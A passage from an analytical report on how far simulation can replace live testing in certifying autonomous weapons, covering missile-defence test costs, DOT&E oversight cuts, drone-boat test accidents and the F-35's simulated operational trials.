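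For **behaviour after loss of communications**, the team can cut the radio link five times on each flight, which gives 300 live trials. An interceptor that misbehaved on average once in every 100 cuts would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. The five cuts on each flight share the same weather and airframe, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 300 independent trials would provide.

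An advocate of live tests would still want a real jammer, because switching off a radio cuts the link completely, while a jammer might let through one message in 20, enough to keep the software from ever registering the link as lost. An official who grants credit claim by claim would use both simulation and live tests. Simulated cuts at thousands of different moments, with the software running on its real computer, could show that it responds correctly once it detects the loss. Only tests with real radio signals could show that it detects a jammed link in the first place. Some of those tests may have to take place indoors, since Wojton and colleagues report that security often prevents testers from transmitting jamming techniques in the open.

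**Abort on command** is about as cheap to test repeatedly. The claim-by-claim official would credit the radio trials, the bench timings and the turning calculation, but would also require complete live aborts, because three parts that work separately may not work together. An advocate of live tests would begin with the complete aborts and have soldiers give the orders while several attackers approach at once. Under those conditions an operator might stop the wrong interceptor, a mistake that no test of the computer would reveal. Operators might make the same mistake in a simulator, so the claim-by-claim official would accept simulator sessions as a way to find such problems, but not as the source of the 99 per cent figure.

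The positions differ on **wrong-target engagement**. An advocate of live tests would fly the interceptor near birds, kites and friendly drones and have the engineers fix any mistakes. But 60 flights cannot demonstrate a rate of one in 100,000, and the advocate would not accept a simulated rate instead. To be consistent, the advocate should restrict the certificate, for example by requiring a soldier to confirm every target or by allowing launches only when friendly aircraft are on the ground. The interceptor would then be less useful against a large attack, when the base needs it most.

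An official who gives credit claim by claim could try to support the whole claim by testing its parts. Suppose the developer adds a monitor with its own small radar, which vetoes any attack on an object of the wrong size or speed. If the camera software picks a wrong target on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor fails to stop one in 100 of those mistakes, a wrong attack will happen on one flight in 100,000. About 3,000 flights without a mistake would support the camera software's figure, compared with about 300,000 to test the whole claim directly.

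The monitor's failure rate has to hold in the cases where the camera software has already made a mistake, and those may be the hardest cases for the monitor too. For example, a friendly drone may have the same size and speed as an attacker. If the monitor misses half of the software's mistakes, the combined failure rate will be one in 2,000 flights, 50 times the limit.

To check the monitor, the team would need to see it stop about 300 of the camera's mistakes without missing one. At one mistake per 1,000 flights, that would take about 300,000 live flights, so splitting the claim has not reduced the live testing needed. The team could use recorded or simulated mistakes instead, but the credit would then depend on whether those mistakes resemble the ones the interceptor would make in service.

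A per-flight failure rate also understates the stakes, because interceptors that run the same software have the same flaws. If one interceptor mistakes a type of friendly drone for a hostile one, every interceptor at the base may do the same.

### What would settle the disagreement

Five questions decide how much simulated evidence the official should accept.

- What can a shortage of money prove? If the developers could afford 300,000 flights, an advocate of live tests would ask for them. That they can't explains why the evidence is missing, but does not obviously make a simulator more accurate. Simulation may not even be the cheap option, as Wojton and colleagues note that collecting the data to validate a model can cost as much as live testing, or more.
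- What follows when nobody may run the live test? No range will let an armed interceptor loose near an airliner to see whether it attacks. The official then has to choose between other evidence and a narrower certificate, and needs a reason to think that the other evidence is good enough.
- What can a few live runs show about rare failures? That depends on whether the runs resemble service conditions and on what testers may properly assume before they start.
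- Can simulation measure rare failures? Simulation finds many faults that engineers can confirm on the range. Measuring how often such faults will occur is much harder, because the simulated world must contain their causes in roughly the right proportions.
- What has each method missed? The US Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and Bradley armoured vehicle ran into trouble in live trials in the 1980s. An advocate of live tests needs such cases to show faults that modelling would have missed, and an advocate of simulation needs cases in which the live trials were the ones that missed something.

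## Cost: what live tests and simulators cost, and what a shortage of money can prove

The argument from cost looks strongest in missile defence. In May 2017 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency used an interceptor to destroy a mock intercontinental missile. The agency put the price of the test at $244 million, according to Scott's *Missile Defense Agency Releases Price Tag of ICBM Interceptor*. At that price, a series of 40 live flights like the radar-hunting drone's would cost almost $10 billion, about as much as the agency spends in a year.

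The money paid for one successful test against a fairly easy target. In the Arms Control Association's *Anti-Missile System Destroys ICBM Target*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of weapons testing, pointed out that the target barely had intercontinental range and flew more slowly than a missile from North Korea to Los Angeles would. Nobody can afford enough of these tests to demonstrate a low failure rate, but that doesn't make a simulated failure rate any more believable.

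### What a live test costs

Earlier tests of the same system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, cost about as much. A failed test in December 2010 cost $240 million, and finding out what had gone wrong cost at least another $91 million, according to official figures in Mostly Missile Defense's *How Much Do GMD Tests Cost?* (2012), a blog post. Each interceptor cost about $70 million. Targets are expensive too. By 2008, estimates for new missile targets had reached $32 million to $65 million each, up from $4.5 million to $8.5 million a few years earlier, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.)

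Most missile-defence tests are cheaper than that. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2022) reviewed what the agency had told Congress about its flight tests between 2017 and 2020. The agency gave costs for 32 tests, which totalled about $1.3 billion, an average of $41 million each. Interceptors added roughly $500 million, raising the average to about $56 million. That average includes both real intercepts and simpler flights that didn't have to hit anything.

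These figures are rough. GAO found that the agency had accounted for only $1.3 billion of the at least $3.5 billion it had requested for flight tests over the period. One estimate included $2 million for a contractor's engineering work, although the figure for the same work in the two earlier tests it was based on was more than $20 million. Arguing that live tests cost too much requires knowing what they cost, and Congress could not learn that from those reports.

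Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, are also expensive to test. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that one type would cost $18 million per missile if the Pentagon bought 100, and that a longer-range Army type would cost $41 million each if it bought 300. A flight test uses up at least one missile, so it costs at least that much, plus the cost of the range, instruments and staff.

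But engineers cannot yet simulate these weapons well enough to stop flight-testing them. According to ExecutiveGov, the budget office says that shielding the electronics and predicting airflow at temperatures of up to 3,000°F "require extensive flight testing". Simulation would save the most money on these weapons, but part of the physics a simulator needs has to come from flight tests.

### Testing's share of the budget, and its share of the delays

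Flight tests take a modest share of the missile-defence budget. The agency requested an average of $1.3 billion a year for them, about 13 per cent of the roughly $10 billion a year it planned to spend in total. Their share of a weapon's lifetime cost is smaller. GAO says operating and maintaining a system can take up to 70 per cent of that cost. If testing takes 13 per cent of the remaining 30 per cent, it accounts for about 4 per cent of the total.

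Live tests would also be hard to justify if they regularly delayed good weapons, but in missile defence, auditors have mostly found that tests were delayed or dropped because of problems elsewhere. GAO's 2020 audit, *Missile Defense*, reports that the Missile Defense Agency completed two of the seven flight tests it had planned for fiscal 2019, and only about a third of its planned tests each year in the decade to 2019. In its 2022 audit, GAO attributed the unstable schedule partly to bad weather, busy ranges and the pandemic. It also blamed the agency for starting production before it had finished development, planning more tests than it could probably carry out, and leaving little or no slack between them.

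The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile shows how this happens. The Air Force planned seven flight tests but had to cut them to five because of delays in finalising the design, according to DefenseScoop. In 2025 the contractor also expected to go well over its planned cost, and the service was considering dropping two tests to save money, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *One Hypersonic Missile's Delay May Explain Comeback of Another* reported. By 2026 the schedule had "effectively zero margin left", and one serious test failure would probably prevent the programme from finishing all five flights within its five-year limit, officials told GAO (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines*, 2026).

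A manager in that position could truthfully say that there was no time for more live tests, but design work had used up that time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon could deliver weapons faster by requiring mature technology at the start. That would leave more time for tests.

Live tests take a long time to prepare. The Missile Defense Agency starts spending on a flight test up to two years ahead and may order the target five or more years ahead. According to Mostly Missile Defense, a former director of the agency argued that about one long-range test a year was the fastest pace that left time to learn from each. If he was right, 40 such tests would take at least about 40 years, even with an unlimited budget.

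Preparing for a live test can be useful in itself. The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?* quotes GAO findings that the agency uncovered performance problems while planning one long-range test and had time to improve the software. GAO took this as evidence for rigorous and frequent live tests. Although the planners found these problems without firing anything, as an advocate of simulation could fairly point out, they were looking for them because they had a real launch to prepare for.

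### What a simulator costs

Simulation can look very cheap compared with live testing. For fiscal 2026, the Missile Defense Agency requested $9.9 million for one Army centre to help accredit the agency's models and simulations, up from $5.1 million two years earlier (*RDTE Vol2 MDA RDTE PB26 Justification Book*, 2025). It requested $463.1 million for its main test programme, about 47 times as much.

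The $9.9 million covers only part of the work of checking models. Other people have to build the models, run them and collect real data to compare them with, and the real data may cost far more than the rest. In *Missile Defense System*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E says it needs realistic intercept flights to validate the models used in simulated tests, including how they represent the debris an intercept leaves behind. The office wants the agency to intercept realistic targets before running any simulated operational tests for the record, so that engineers can compare the modeled debris with real debris.

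Live tests and simulation therefore share some costs. One intercept can both test the weapon and validate the simulator, so charging the full $244 million to each would count it twice. But a manager who cancels the flight loses both benefits. GAO warned in 2020 that without the missing flight tests the agency could not fully evaluate its weapons or conduct simulations.

A simulator also goes out of date. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, another chapter of the same report, rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon is developing validated, detailed models. Each new enemy missile requires more modelling, and each new version of the defender's own software may need fresh checks. Even a generous budget may not buy a usable simulator on time, as happened when the F-35 programme had to start again on its simulator.

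Once a simulator works, an extra run costs very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that one costs $100 million to build and validate and $10 million a year to keep current. Over ten years it costs $200 million, whether the team runs it once or a billion times. That is the price of about five average missile-defence flight tests, so a programme with expensive flights has a strong reason to buy a simulator. Yet GAO's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2024) found that most American hypersonic programmes were not using a related set of tools, modern digital engineering tools such as virtual versions of the physical product.

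### Short of money for both

The Missile Defense Agency ran short of money for both live tests and simulation, although an agency that finds live tests too expensive might be expected to spend more on simulation.

In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency had also been developing a detailed digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system, from sensors to interceptors, but it withdrew the funding in fiscal 2024 and restored none in fiscal 2025. DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess how well the system works without such a tool. The lack of a simulation also affects new weapons. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reported that the office was worried about assessing two interceptors still in development.

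Arguing for reliance on simulation because live tests are unaffordable would have been awkward here, because the official would have had too few flights and no system-level simulator. The agency could still use models of individual weapons and run ground tests with real hardware, but neither could fully replace a simulation of the whole system.

The shortage was also partly reversible. In fiscal 2025 the agency received $530 million for ships that record missile tests at sea, enough to replace one ageing vessel and pay part of the cost of a second. DOT&E says this resolved one of its main reasons for rejecting the plan. The new ships should be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031. The same money would pay for roughly two long-range intercept tests, but the ships will serve many tests, and the data they record can also help validate models. The agency has begun to redesign its whole approach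 around more frequent tests.

So when programme managers say they cannot afford live tests, the official should ask who decided that and whether the decision could change. A budget limit is a choice about priorities, though often a reasonable one. Congress may prefer to buy more interceptors and accept more doubt about each, but that choice provides no evidence about how well they work.

Some live evidence is missing even though the money to produce it has already been spent. Patriot air-defence batteries have fought in Ukraine, and testers could learn a great deal from their performance there. But DOT&E says it does not have access to the US Army data it needs to assess that performance. It describes the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real engagements as highly valuable for judging performance, improving software and deciding what to add to the test programme. Such data could also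 help to validate a simulator for the next version of a weapon.

### Fewer people to check the results

Relying more on simulation also means paying independent checkers. Everyone watching the range can see an interceptor miss, but an error in a debris model may be visible only to a specialist with the code, the live data and the time to compare them.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E's authorised civilian posts cut from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said that the office had redundant and non-essential functions and projected savings of $300 million a year, enough to pay for little more than one long-range intercept test annually.

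GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of authorised posts had risen to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain all of that fall, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But the staff who remained told GAO they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. GAO also found that the Pentagon disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months when it stopped work on a support contract.

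Two of the losses are directly relevant to simulation and autonomy. The office closed its directorate for networked, space and missile-defence systems and another for emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It also set up new units for space and cyber, so some of the work will have moved. In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition.

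GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with staff about their own workload, and Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon going undetected. Still, an official who accepts more simulated evidence needs more people who can tell a good simulator from a bad one. A programme that cuts both live tests and these reviewers saves money but makes its simulated results harder to trust.

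### Do cheap drones weaken the cost argument?

Most autonomous weapons will cost far less than a missile interceptor. Suppose a test flight of a small drone costs $1,000 (another invented figure), including staff and range time. The 3,000 faultless flights that would support a rate of one wrong target in 1,000 flights would then cost $3 million. The 300,000 flights for a rate of one in 100,000 would cost $300 million, compared with about $12 trillion at the average price of a missile-defence test.

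So the cost argument can be wrong for a drone even where it is plainly right for an interceptor. A developer who says the programme could afford only 40 flights should have to show what one more would have cost. The drone's warhead adds little to that cost, because testers can fly most trials without one and have the drone break off its dive at the last moment.

Cheap flights also weaken the financial case for a simulator. The hypothetical simulator costs as much over ten years as 200,000 flights at $1,000 each. It may still be worth buying for reasons other than saving money, since it can simulate scenes that no test range can reproduce and test each new software version overnight.

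Cheap drones weaken the cost argument but don't eliminate it, because a live test also needs targets, jammers, permission to transmit and instruments to record what happened. In its chapter on test resources, DOT&E asks for ranges with continuously updated stand-ins for uncrewed systems, and for the radio spectrum and instruments those ranges need. It also asks for a credible synthetic range to speed up work on autonomous systems, so it does not expect cheap aircraft to make simulation unnecessary.

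Time is also a limit. A team that flies 200 times a day would need about four years for 300,000 flights. Ten teams could finish in five months, but they would have to start again if the developers retrained the software after three months.

Low prices may also tempt officials to test less. A commander may reasonably accept thin evidence about a $5,000 drone's hit rate, because if it fails to find its target, the force loses $5,000 and can send another. But the low price does not reduce the harm to passengers if the drone attacks a bus, so it does not justify thin evidence about how often the drone attacks the wrong target.

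### What a shortage of money can justify

It can be rational to skip a live test when it really is expensive. Another invented example shows why, and what skipping the test implies for the simulated result.

An official thinks a new interceptor design has a 20 per cent chance of a serious defect. Finding the defect before the weapon enters service would save $350 million in repairs and replacements. Simulation finds 40 per cent of such defects and never raises a false alarm. A $40 million live test campaign finds 70 per cent of the defects that simulation missed.

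Of 1,000 designs like this one, 200 would have a defect. Simulation would find 80 of the defective designs and miss 120. The 800 sound designs would also pass, so 120 of the 920 designs with a clean simulation, or 13 per cent, would be defective. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a defect from 20 per cent to 13 per cent.

Live campaigns for all 920 designs would find 84 of the remaining defects and save $29.4 billion. That is $32.0 million per campaign, less than the $40 million each one costs, so on these figures the official should skip the live campaign. (Averaged over all 1,000 designs, before any are simulated, the saving is $29.4 million each.) A campaign that found nothing would lower the chance of a defect to about 4 per cent, but that extra confidence would be worth less than the $40 million spent.

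If the design is more novel and the starting chance of a defect is 40 per cent, a clean simulation lowers that chance to 29 per cent. The live campaign is then worth $70.0 million, so the official should buy it. Buying is justified when the starting chance is above about 25 per cent.

The official can therefore have a good financial reason to field a weapon without the live campaign. But if the range halved its price to $20 million, the campaign would be worth buying even for the less novel design, though the chance of a defect after a clean simulation would still be 13 per cent. The price affects whether the official should look for more evidence, but not the strength of the evidence from the simulation.

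The decision to skip the live campaign also depends on what share of defects the simulation finds, which the official may not know. If it finds only 10 per cent instead of 40, a clean result leaves an 18 per cent chance of a defect, and the live campaign is worth $45.0 million. The official should skip the campaign only if the simulation finds at least about 22 per cent of defects. Estimating that share requires comparing past simulations with faults found some other way, usually in live tests or in service. For a new kind of learned software, there may be few past cases.

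The $350 million loss estimate matters just as much, because it covers repairs and replacements but leaves out anyone the weapon might kill by mistake. If the full loss from an undetected defect is more than about $438 million, the live campaign is worth its price even at a 20 per cent starting chance. A programme that pays for the tests but not for the harm will tend to underestimate the loss.

Producing a system before live tests show that it works can lead to large losses. The Missile Defense Agency built and delivered 12 interceptors of a new type before it had tested one successfully. Both test flights failed, and the flight-test cost of confirming that the interceptor worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington nonprofit. The agency also faced the prospect of refitting interceptors it had already received.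 An official who can't afford to test fully before fielding can at least limit the loss by starting with a small batch.

An advocate of simulation might argue, perhaps correctly, that the $40 million would be better spent on the simulator. In the example, simulation and live tests together find 82 per cent of defects, so an improved simulator would have to find 82 per cent by itself to do as well. Unlike a finished live campaign, it could also be used for the next design. But the reason to rely more on the simulator would then be that it found more defects, and the official would need evidence of that, which neither spending nor saving $40 million provides.

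If the official skips the campaign, they should record on the certificate that there is a 13 per cent chance of a serious defect and that they accepted this risk because reducing it would have cost too much. A commander who knows the risk can plan around it, for instance by keeping an older interceptor in reserve, but a certificate that called the design proven in simulation would hide it.

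## Danger and missing enemy targets: tests that cannot be run live

Danger and missing targets seem better reasons than cost to rely on simulation, because they can rule out a live test even for a rich programme. Whatever its budget, the US Navy could not fire a live missile at a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard, or buy an enemy's newest submarine to practise on. But testers have found ways to avoid many of the dangers, and an enemy weapon that is too poorly understood to copy may also be too poorly understood to simulate.

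### How testers make dangerous trials possible

A warship's last chance to stop an incoming missile is to shoot it down close to the ship, which is dangerous even when it works. If a gun hits a missile flying at 700 metres a second when it is 500 metres away, the wreckage can reach the ship in less than a second. The Navy therefore tests its close-in defences on the Self-Defense Test Ship, an old destroyer that it can operate by remote control. Testers launch threats at the ship while operators elsewhere control its defensive weapons (Rodriguez, 2025, *Self Defense Test Ship Returns Home to Naval Surface Warfare Center*). Because no crew is aboard, they avoid the safety limits that apply to other ships.

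*USS Paul F. Foster (DD 964)* (Almeida, 2010) reports that the target for live fire is a barge that the ship tows 150 feet behind it. The geometry is therefore slightly artificial, but the incoming weapons and the ship's defences are real.

The first test ship entered service in 1994. The Navy ran it with or without a crew, depending on how dangerous the incoming weapons were, according to the Naval Historical Center. This precaution was sensible because live fire damaged the ship badly enough to require repairs to its hull, internal structure and piping, according to Marine Link's *NAVSEA's Self Defense Test Ship Returns To Sea* (1999).

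Its successor is now about 50 years old. It came out of a 14-month refit in June 2025 with a new radar, and Rodriguez says it will be available for tests through fiscal 2028. DOT&E warns that the ship is nearing the end of its service life and that the Navy will need a replacement for future test programmes. If the Navy doesn't provide one, a programme manager in 2030 may say that close-in defence is too dangerous to test live, when in fact the Navy used to run such tests and stopped paying for the ship.

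Other hazards also have practical remedies. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going and could injure someone far away, so DOT&E wants ranges to install safety equipment made for high-energy lasers before testers use these weapons in realistic open-air trials. A long-range missile needs a large empty area in case it goes astray, so the office wants the Pentagon to open long flight corridors over land, with places for missiles to come down. These remedies cost money and take up land and airspace, but they make live tests possible.

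Testers can also use simulation to replace one dangerous part of a live trial. In air-combat trials, they use a system called Open-Air Battle Shaping instead of firing real missiles at crewed aircraft. It tracks the aircraft and ground radars, models the missiles they would have fired, and works out in real time who would have been shot down. The pilots, aircraft and radars are real, so only the missile's flight and its effect depend on a model. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* chapter describes a similar trial in March 2025, in which the Navy tracked a real, manoeuvring hypersonic target and simulated only the interceptor, as a rehearsal for a planned live intercept.

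The usual precautions are simpler for a small autonomous weapon. Testers can replace the warhead with an inert one of the same weight, so the weapon flies and chooses targets as it normally would. The test omits only the explosion, which they can measure separately on a stand. This suits learned software well because the hard question is which target the weapon chooses, and that doesn't depend on whether the warhead is live.

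Testers can also fit a remote shutdown so that an operator can stop the weapon if it heads the wrong way. The shutdown must work even when the autonomy software has failed, so the stop command should not have to pass through that software to reach the engine.

### Two accidents with drone boats

Two accidents off California in 2025 showed the danger of live trials of autonomous craft. In one, Reuters reported, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel made by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat. The boat's captain was thrown into the water and rescued, and declined medical attention.

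A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into its side at speed, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. The collision was apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

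One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

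The collision supports the view that destructive tests are easier with no crew aboard. It endangered two boats, which may cost up to a few million dollars each, but no sailors. A programme can plan to lose a few boats only if no one is aboard. Developers of AI-flown fighters, however, have put safety pilots in their test aircraft, so a crash could still kill someone.

The towing accident shows that uncrewed boats can still endanger the people who tow, launch, refuel and recover them, because nobody is aboard to pull back the throttle if the boat starts by itself. Testers can reduce this risk with simple rules, such as physically disconnecting the engine before anyone attaches a towline. Neither accident shows that live trials of autonomous boats are too dangerous to run.

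Advocates of live tests can also cite both accidents. If the anonymous source is right, the trouble arose partly in the connection between one company's software and another company's boat. A simulator that modelled the connection as specified might well have missed the fault, though a bench test with both companies' real computers might have found it without putting anyone in the water.

### What danger really forbids

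Most hazards make a live test more expensive or slower. Testers can manage the danger with remote control, distance, inert warheads and safety equipment, but these all add costs, so the argument from danger becomes an argument from cost. Danger rules out a live test only when the harm is part of what the testers want to observe.

The radar-hunting drone comes close to being a case that cannot be tested live, because nobody may release an armed drone over a town to see whether it attacks a bus. But the official wants to know which target the drone would select, and testers can often observe that without letting it attack.

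Air forces already test some weapons by carrying them on an aircraft without releasing them. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* chapter lists these captive-carry trials among that aircraft's planned tests. The drone team could mount the drone's camera and computer under a small crewed aircraft, fly over a real town at the drone's usual height, and record every object that the software would have attacked. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, the aircraft would pass 300,000 vehicles in 300 hours, as many as the drone would pass in 1,500 sorties over 200 vehicles each. Civilians would have parked those vehicles, so the team wouldn't have to guess how civilians park.

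A captive-carry trial leaves out the dive, when the drone gets a closer view of its target and its decision may change. The team could test that on a range with inert drones and empty buses. Neither trial would include a town at war. Testers can put smoke, jammers and mannequins on a range, but they cannot make several hundred people panic among falling bombs. This part of the test really is forbidden, so the official can only rely on simulation or recordings from real wars, or issue a certificate that excludes towns.

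When a live test is forbidden, the official needs simulation more but has very little basis for judging how accurate it is. To validate a simulated crowd under fire, the team needs to compare it with a real one, and the rule that forbids the test also forbids staging that comparison. Footage from past wars can help show how people move, but it was probably not shot by the drone's camera from the drone's height.

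When a test can't be run live, there is sometimes a physical alternative to computer simulation. Some satellite tests are impractical in orbit, and DOT&E wants space simulation chambers to replace or supplement them, especially to find out how satellites survive lasers, microwaves and kinetic attacks. These chambers expose real hardware to a physical copy of its surroundings. The test is artificial, but its result doesn't depend on an engineer's model of how the hardware will respond.

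### Targets that nobody has

Even on a perfectly safe range, live tests require targets to shoot at or threats to hide from. Testers lack physical stand-ins, called threat surrogates, for many of the enemy systems that American forces expect to face.

One example is the GQM-163, a supersonic target that the Navy uses to stand in for the anti-ship missiles a warship would have to shoot down. DOT&E says it needs to manoeuvre evasively like a real missile, dive as steeply as some of them do, and fly farther. It also needs better electronic-warfare equipment, so that a ship's defences respond as they would in combat. A ship that shoots down a GQM-163 has shown that it can hit a very fast target, but an enemy missile may be harder to hit because it swerves or jams the ship's radar. The Navy is looking into improving the target's performance and is adding some better jamming equipment. It also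 lacks a target that imitates missiles that approach below the speed of sound and then accelerate past it.

The gap is wider under water. DOT&E says the Navy needs a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and it cannot use one of its own because they are all nuclear-powered. It also needs stand-ins for the decoys that enemy submarines launch. For trials in which a torpedo hits its target, the Navy is investigating using submarines that are about to leave service. These would move and react as a real target does, but a nuclear-powered submarine would presumably not sound like a diesel-electric one.

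Testers also want full-scale stand-ins for enemy fighters, bombers and helicopters. The Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to play the enemy and has to ask the other services for them. The Missile Defense Agency did not fly a hypersonic target in a flight mission until fiscal 2025.

DOT&E wants ranges to have enough movable shells that look like enemy vehicles, with the right coatings, reflectivity, camouflage and decoys. This matters especially for a weapon like the radar-hunting drone. A vehicle's appearance may not affect a missile that homes on a radar's signal, but it does affect camera software trained on pictures. If the range has only a plywood radar, the drone's 37 hits show only that it can recognise a plywood copy, not a real radar. Better shells would require some money and some knowledge of the enemy's paint, but no major scientific advance.

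Sometimes testers have a good surrogate but too few copies. The F-35 fighter's testers had 16 emulators that reproduce the signals of modern air-defence radars, and the programme had to move 13 of them from Nevada to a range off California for four trials of electronic attack. DOT&E reports that the move began in August 2019, that the equipment was in place with the latest software by April 2020, and that the team flew all four trials that July.

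### The F-35's simulated battles

A real enemy could have far more radars and missiles than that, many of them newer than anything on an American range. That gap was the main reason for building the Joint Simulation Environment, which is the fullest precedent so far for using tests against simulated threats as evidence in a major weapons decision.

In *Joint Simulation Environment*, a briefing for the Navy's aviation command, Smith (2018) said that testers could not run a significant percentage of the F-35's operational test points on open-air ranges. They could no longer fly a few aircraft against a few opponents and scale the result up to a whole theatre of war, because two fighters that can evade one radar may not evade 20 that share what they detect. By 2020 DOT&E was calling the Joint Simulation Environment the only place, other than combat against a near-peer enemy, to evaluate the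 F-35 adequately.

Pilots sit in cockpits inside domes, with the simulated world projected around them. The 2018 design had 14 cockpits and could simulate thousands of aircraft, ships, missiles and ground forces. Its models of enemy aircraft and missiles came partly from two military intelligence centres, and Smith described partnerships with both to make sure engineers integrated the models properly. A component called the F-35 In-a-Box supplies the simulated aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*, it runs the real aircraft's software and uses the same main processor.

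The test plan required 64 scored trials in the simulator:

- 31 in which F-35s fought enemy aircraft, attacked ground targets and destroyed air defences;
- 22 in which they defended against cruise missiles;
- 11 in which they defended against enemy aircraft.

Simulated trials made up 42 per cent of the mission trials required, according to the fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. That implies about 150 trials in all, of which testers flew nearly 90 in the open air. The F-35 also went through live weapons trials, cold-weather tests and deployments to ships, so even this programme did not rely mainly on simulation.

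The simulator was six years late. In 2015 the programme office moved the work from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to a government team, expecting to finish in 2017. The schedule then slipped by almost a year every year, according to the fiscal 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. In May 2021 an independent review by three university research institutes concluded that the project needed more money and people.

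A dispute over ownership added to the delay. Lockheed Martin claimed that it had paid for parts of the In-a-Box software itself and wanted licence fees, while the programme office replied that the government had already paid for all of it. Aviation Week reported that the two sides settled, but that testers then found several major deficiencies in the software that took a few years to fix.

Much of the work went into validating the simulator by comparing its parts, and then the whole system, with data from F-35 flight tests. The 16 radar emulators were too few to stage the big battle, but flights against them helped to show whether the simulated F-35 detected a radar at about the right moment. DOT&E warned that without such open-air data, the simulator "could provide misleading results" to the people deciding about the aircraft. Flights against a few emulators can support a model of how one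 F-35 interacts with one radar, but the team still had to extrapolate the behaviour of a dense network of defences because no range could reproduce it.

By October 2022 the team had two faults left that it had to fix before testing. Around then, the operational testers proposed what AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, calls a non-traditional approach to accreditation. The testers joined the validation team and took over management of the simulator programme. This sped up the work and brought in their flight-test experience. But the people waiting to use the simulator were now helping to validate it, which made an outside check more important.

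An executive committee accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023, when the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* says the office examined how the team would work round these deficiencies, judged that the tests would be adequate, and let the tests go ahead. Pilots finished the last of the 64 trials on 21 September. The scored trials had been delayed by six years and took less than a month. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the following March.

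### Keeping the simulator up to date

Before these trials began, Aviation Week noted that newer software was already replacing, in operational jets, the version of the F-35 that went on to pass them. The *Director's Introduction* to a later DOT&E annual report called the simulator critical to finishing the F-35's tests but added that the simulator's validated baseline must be updated as the aircraft and its weapons change.

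Updating the simulator to match the aircraft's software has been slow. The next version of the software first flew in December 2021. Engineers started putting the matching In-a-Box model into the simulator in August 2024, and they expect accreditation early in fiscal 2027, about five years after the first flight. DOT&E also found that the programme had contracted for only one further model after a release due the following year, and called this unacceptable. The programme office says it will order more as its upgrade plan matures.

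The aircraft's software has kept changing in the meantime. The programme had planned three test versions of the new release but needed at least 13. In fiscal 2025 testers filed 17 deficiency reports against it, and DOT&E says many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. Nobody could therefore assume that the 2023 results applied to the new release.

These delays weaken the advocates' argument that a team can retest each new version of learned software in a simulator overnight. For the F-35, loading a new version has meant years of integration, licensing and validation. A drone with one camera would be far easier to update than a fighter with several kinds of sensor. But the official should ask how long it took to get from new software to an accredited simulator in the last update before accepting that the next can be done overnight.

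The F-35 programme planned to reduce flight tests by using simulation to test more of its new software in Lockheed Martin's own laboratories. In 2021, DOT&E reported that this had not worked because the laboratories could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or enough targets.

### A precedent with pilots in the cockpits

Human pilots flew all 64 trials, so the case is a precedent for accepting results from trials with simulated threats, but not for certifying learned autonomy in a simulator.

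The simulator had to give the pilots a believable enemy. It did not have to show that the pilots could be trusted, because the official already knew a good deal about how trained pilots behave from flight tests, exercises and wars. A learned weapon picks the target itself, and its ability to pick correctly is in doubt.

Pilots also overlook flaws in simulated images that might mislead trained software. If the simulated hills are a little too smooth, a pilot still sees hills, but an image classifier may respond to the smoothness.

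The trials tested whether F-35s could complete difficult missions and survive, a question that 64 trials can help to answer. They did not measure the rate of wrong attacks.

A program that replaced the pilot could run in the F-35 simulator, as the aircraft's own mission software did, and the simulated radars and missiles would be just as useful for testing it. But accreditation applies only to a stated use. Before the official accepted such a program's results, someone would have to show that it behaves in the simulated cockpit much as it does in the air. The comparison with F-35 flight tests was meant to check only the simulation of the aircraft and its surroundings.

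### When simulation can replace a missing enemy

Whether simulation can fill a gap left by a missing target depends on why the target is missing.

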